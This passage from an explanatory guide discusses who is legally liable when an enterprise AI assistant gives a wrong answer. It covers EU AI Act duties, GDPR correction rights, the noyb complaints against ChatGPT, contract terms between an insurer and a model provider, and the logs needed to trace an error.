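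| Assessing job applicants, or deciding on promotion or dismissal | Yes |
| Assessing an individual's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Helping an authority decide who is entitled to public benefits | Yes |

Most enterprise question-answering systems belong in the first two rows. The other rows have some exceptions, such as for narrow procedural tasks, but these don't apply if the system profiles people. A system can move down the table without a change to its software. If managers start asking the leave assistant which employees to promote, and the insurer adopts this as an intended use, the insurer can take on the duties of a provider.

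An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses like those in the table, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A system already on the market by then generally comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must eventually use compliant systems regardless.

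The provider of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing the model would not automatically count, but an unplanned replacement that made the system less accurate than the requirements allow probably would.

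When a system continues to learn after release, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires the provider to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An assistant that saves its own answers and retrieves them for the next user has such a loop.

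American rules for medical devices offer a more detailed model. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) together with the device. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, calls for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

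If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Under the AI Act, providers assess most of the high-risk uses in the table themselves, so no outside body approves their plan in advance.

The insurer's assistant needs neither procedure, but the insurer could write a similar plan with its provider. For example, the insurer might accept a new model without fresh approval if the assistant still answers every question about medical cover correctly and no more than 1% of its other correct answers become wrong. Anything outside those limits would go back to the department that owns the policy. The insurer and provider would then have agreed in advance who has to act, which is harder to settle after an error.

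The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and providers and deployers must retain the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell the provider about risks. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

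Outside the high-risk category, the duties are lighter. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, but a company that fine-tunes such a model rarely takes them on. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it generally does so only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

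The Act also gives the employee little direct help. The Munich court refused to base the publishers' claim on the Act because it only lets them complain to a supervisory authority, alongside any remedies they have under other laws.

### The right to correct personal data

If the wrong answer is about an individual, data protection law applies. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. The insurer would have to correct an error in "You have already taken ten weeks of leave," but these articles don't cover "Parental leave is 12 weeks" because it is not personal data.

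The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has tested how these duties apply to language models. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him.

In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no criminal record. ChatGPT had described him as a convicted murderer who killed two of his children, along with true details such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI let it search the web. But noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and that a company can't comply with the law by hiding inaccurate data from users while continuing to process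 it.

Neither complaint appears to have led to a published final decision, so regulators still have to settle whether a block is enough. The European data protection authorities' joint task force gave some indication of their view in a May 2024 report on ChatGPT. It wrote that technical impossibility can't justify a failure to comply, and that warning users about unreliable output is helpful but doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy.

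This creates a difficulty because nobody can yet reliably edit a single fact in a model and show that the old one is gone. The insurer can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping personal data out of the weights. If the assistant looks up an employee's remaining leave in the personnel database each time, every answer after a correction will draw on the corrected record, as long as no other copy of the old number remains.

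### What a contract can and can't shift

A contract between the insurer and the provider determines which of them ultimately bears a loss, but it doesn't bind the employee. Aesthetify had hired a contractor to build its chatbot and still lost. The insurer should therefore expect to handle the employee's claim itself and then try to recover the money from the provider.

The insurer may find it difficult to recover its losses from the model provider. Standard terms for hosted models commonly make the customer responsible for checking whether outputs are accurate and suitable. They often limit the provider's liability to about a year's fees, and when providers promise to cover third-party claims, the promise usually applies to copyright claims and not to wrong answers. If the insurer pays the provider €60,000 a year, claims from two customers with hospital bills of €40,000 each would exceed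 the limit. Under the Product Liability Directive, neither the insurer nor the provider can use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

A larger customer may be able to negotiate better terms. The most useful ones would follow the way the system works:

- The provider answers for the model, the software that runs it and the accuracy of its notices about changes.
- The insurer answers for its documents, search, instructions and approved answers.
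- Each tells the other about a planned change early enough to repeat the tests, and the old version remains available until the insurer has finished.
- Each keeps its records for an agreed period and helps to investigate a reported error.

A division by component works only if the two companies can find out which component failed, and neither has all the evidence.

| Record | Who usually has it | What it helps to establish |
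|---|---|---|
| The question, the answer and the time | Insurer | What the employee read, and whether she relied on it |
| Document versions, search results and the full prompt | Insurer | Whether the old policy reached the model |
| Changes to documents, search and instructions, with the person who approved each | Insurer | Whether somebody at the insurer introduced the error |
| The exact model version and its settings | Provider, and the insurer in part | Whether the model changed before the answer |
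| Software versions, server routing and content filters | Provider | Whether a fault in the service affected the request |
| Test results before and after each change | Both, for their own tests | Whether each took reasonable care |
| Earlier reports of the same error | Both | When each of them knew |

The insurer should save the request number that the provider returns with each answer, so that it can link its records to the provider's. Without that number, the provider may have the right entry but be unable to find it. The insurer also has to decide how long to keep its own records. The AI Act requires high-risk logs to be kept for at least six months, but people often have years to bring a claim. Keeping every question for years would put employees' privacy at risk. A reasonable compromise is to delete most entries after a set period and keep those connected with a complaint until it is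 resolved.

Suppose the employee's entry from June still exists. If the prompt contained last year's policy, the insurer caused the error and has no case against the provider. If it contained only the new policy, and the same prompt had produced "16 weeks" in every test before the model changed, the insurer has good evidence against the provider, subject to the limit in the contract. The employee doesn't have to wait for the two companies to agree, because either way her employer's assistant gave her the wrong number.
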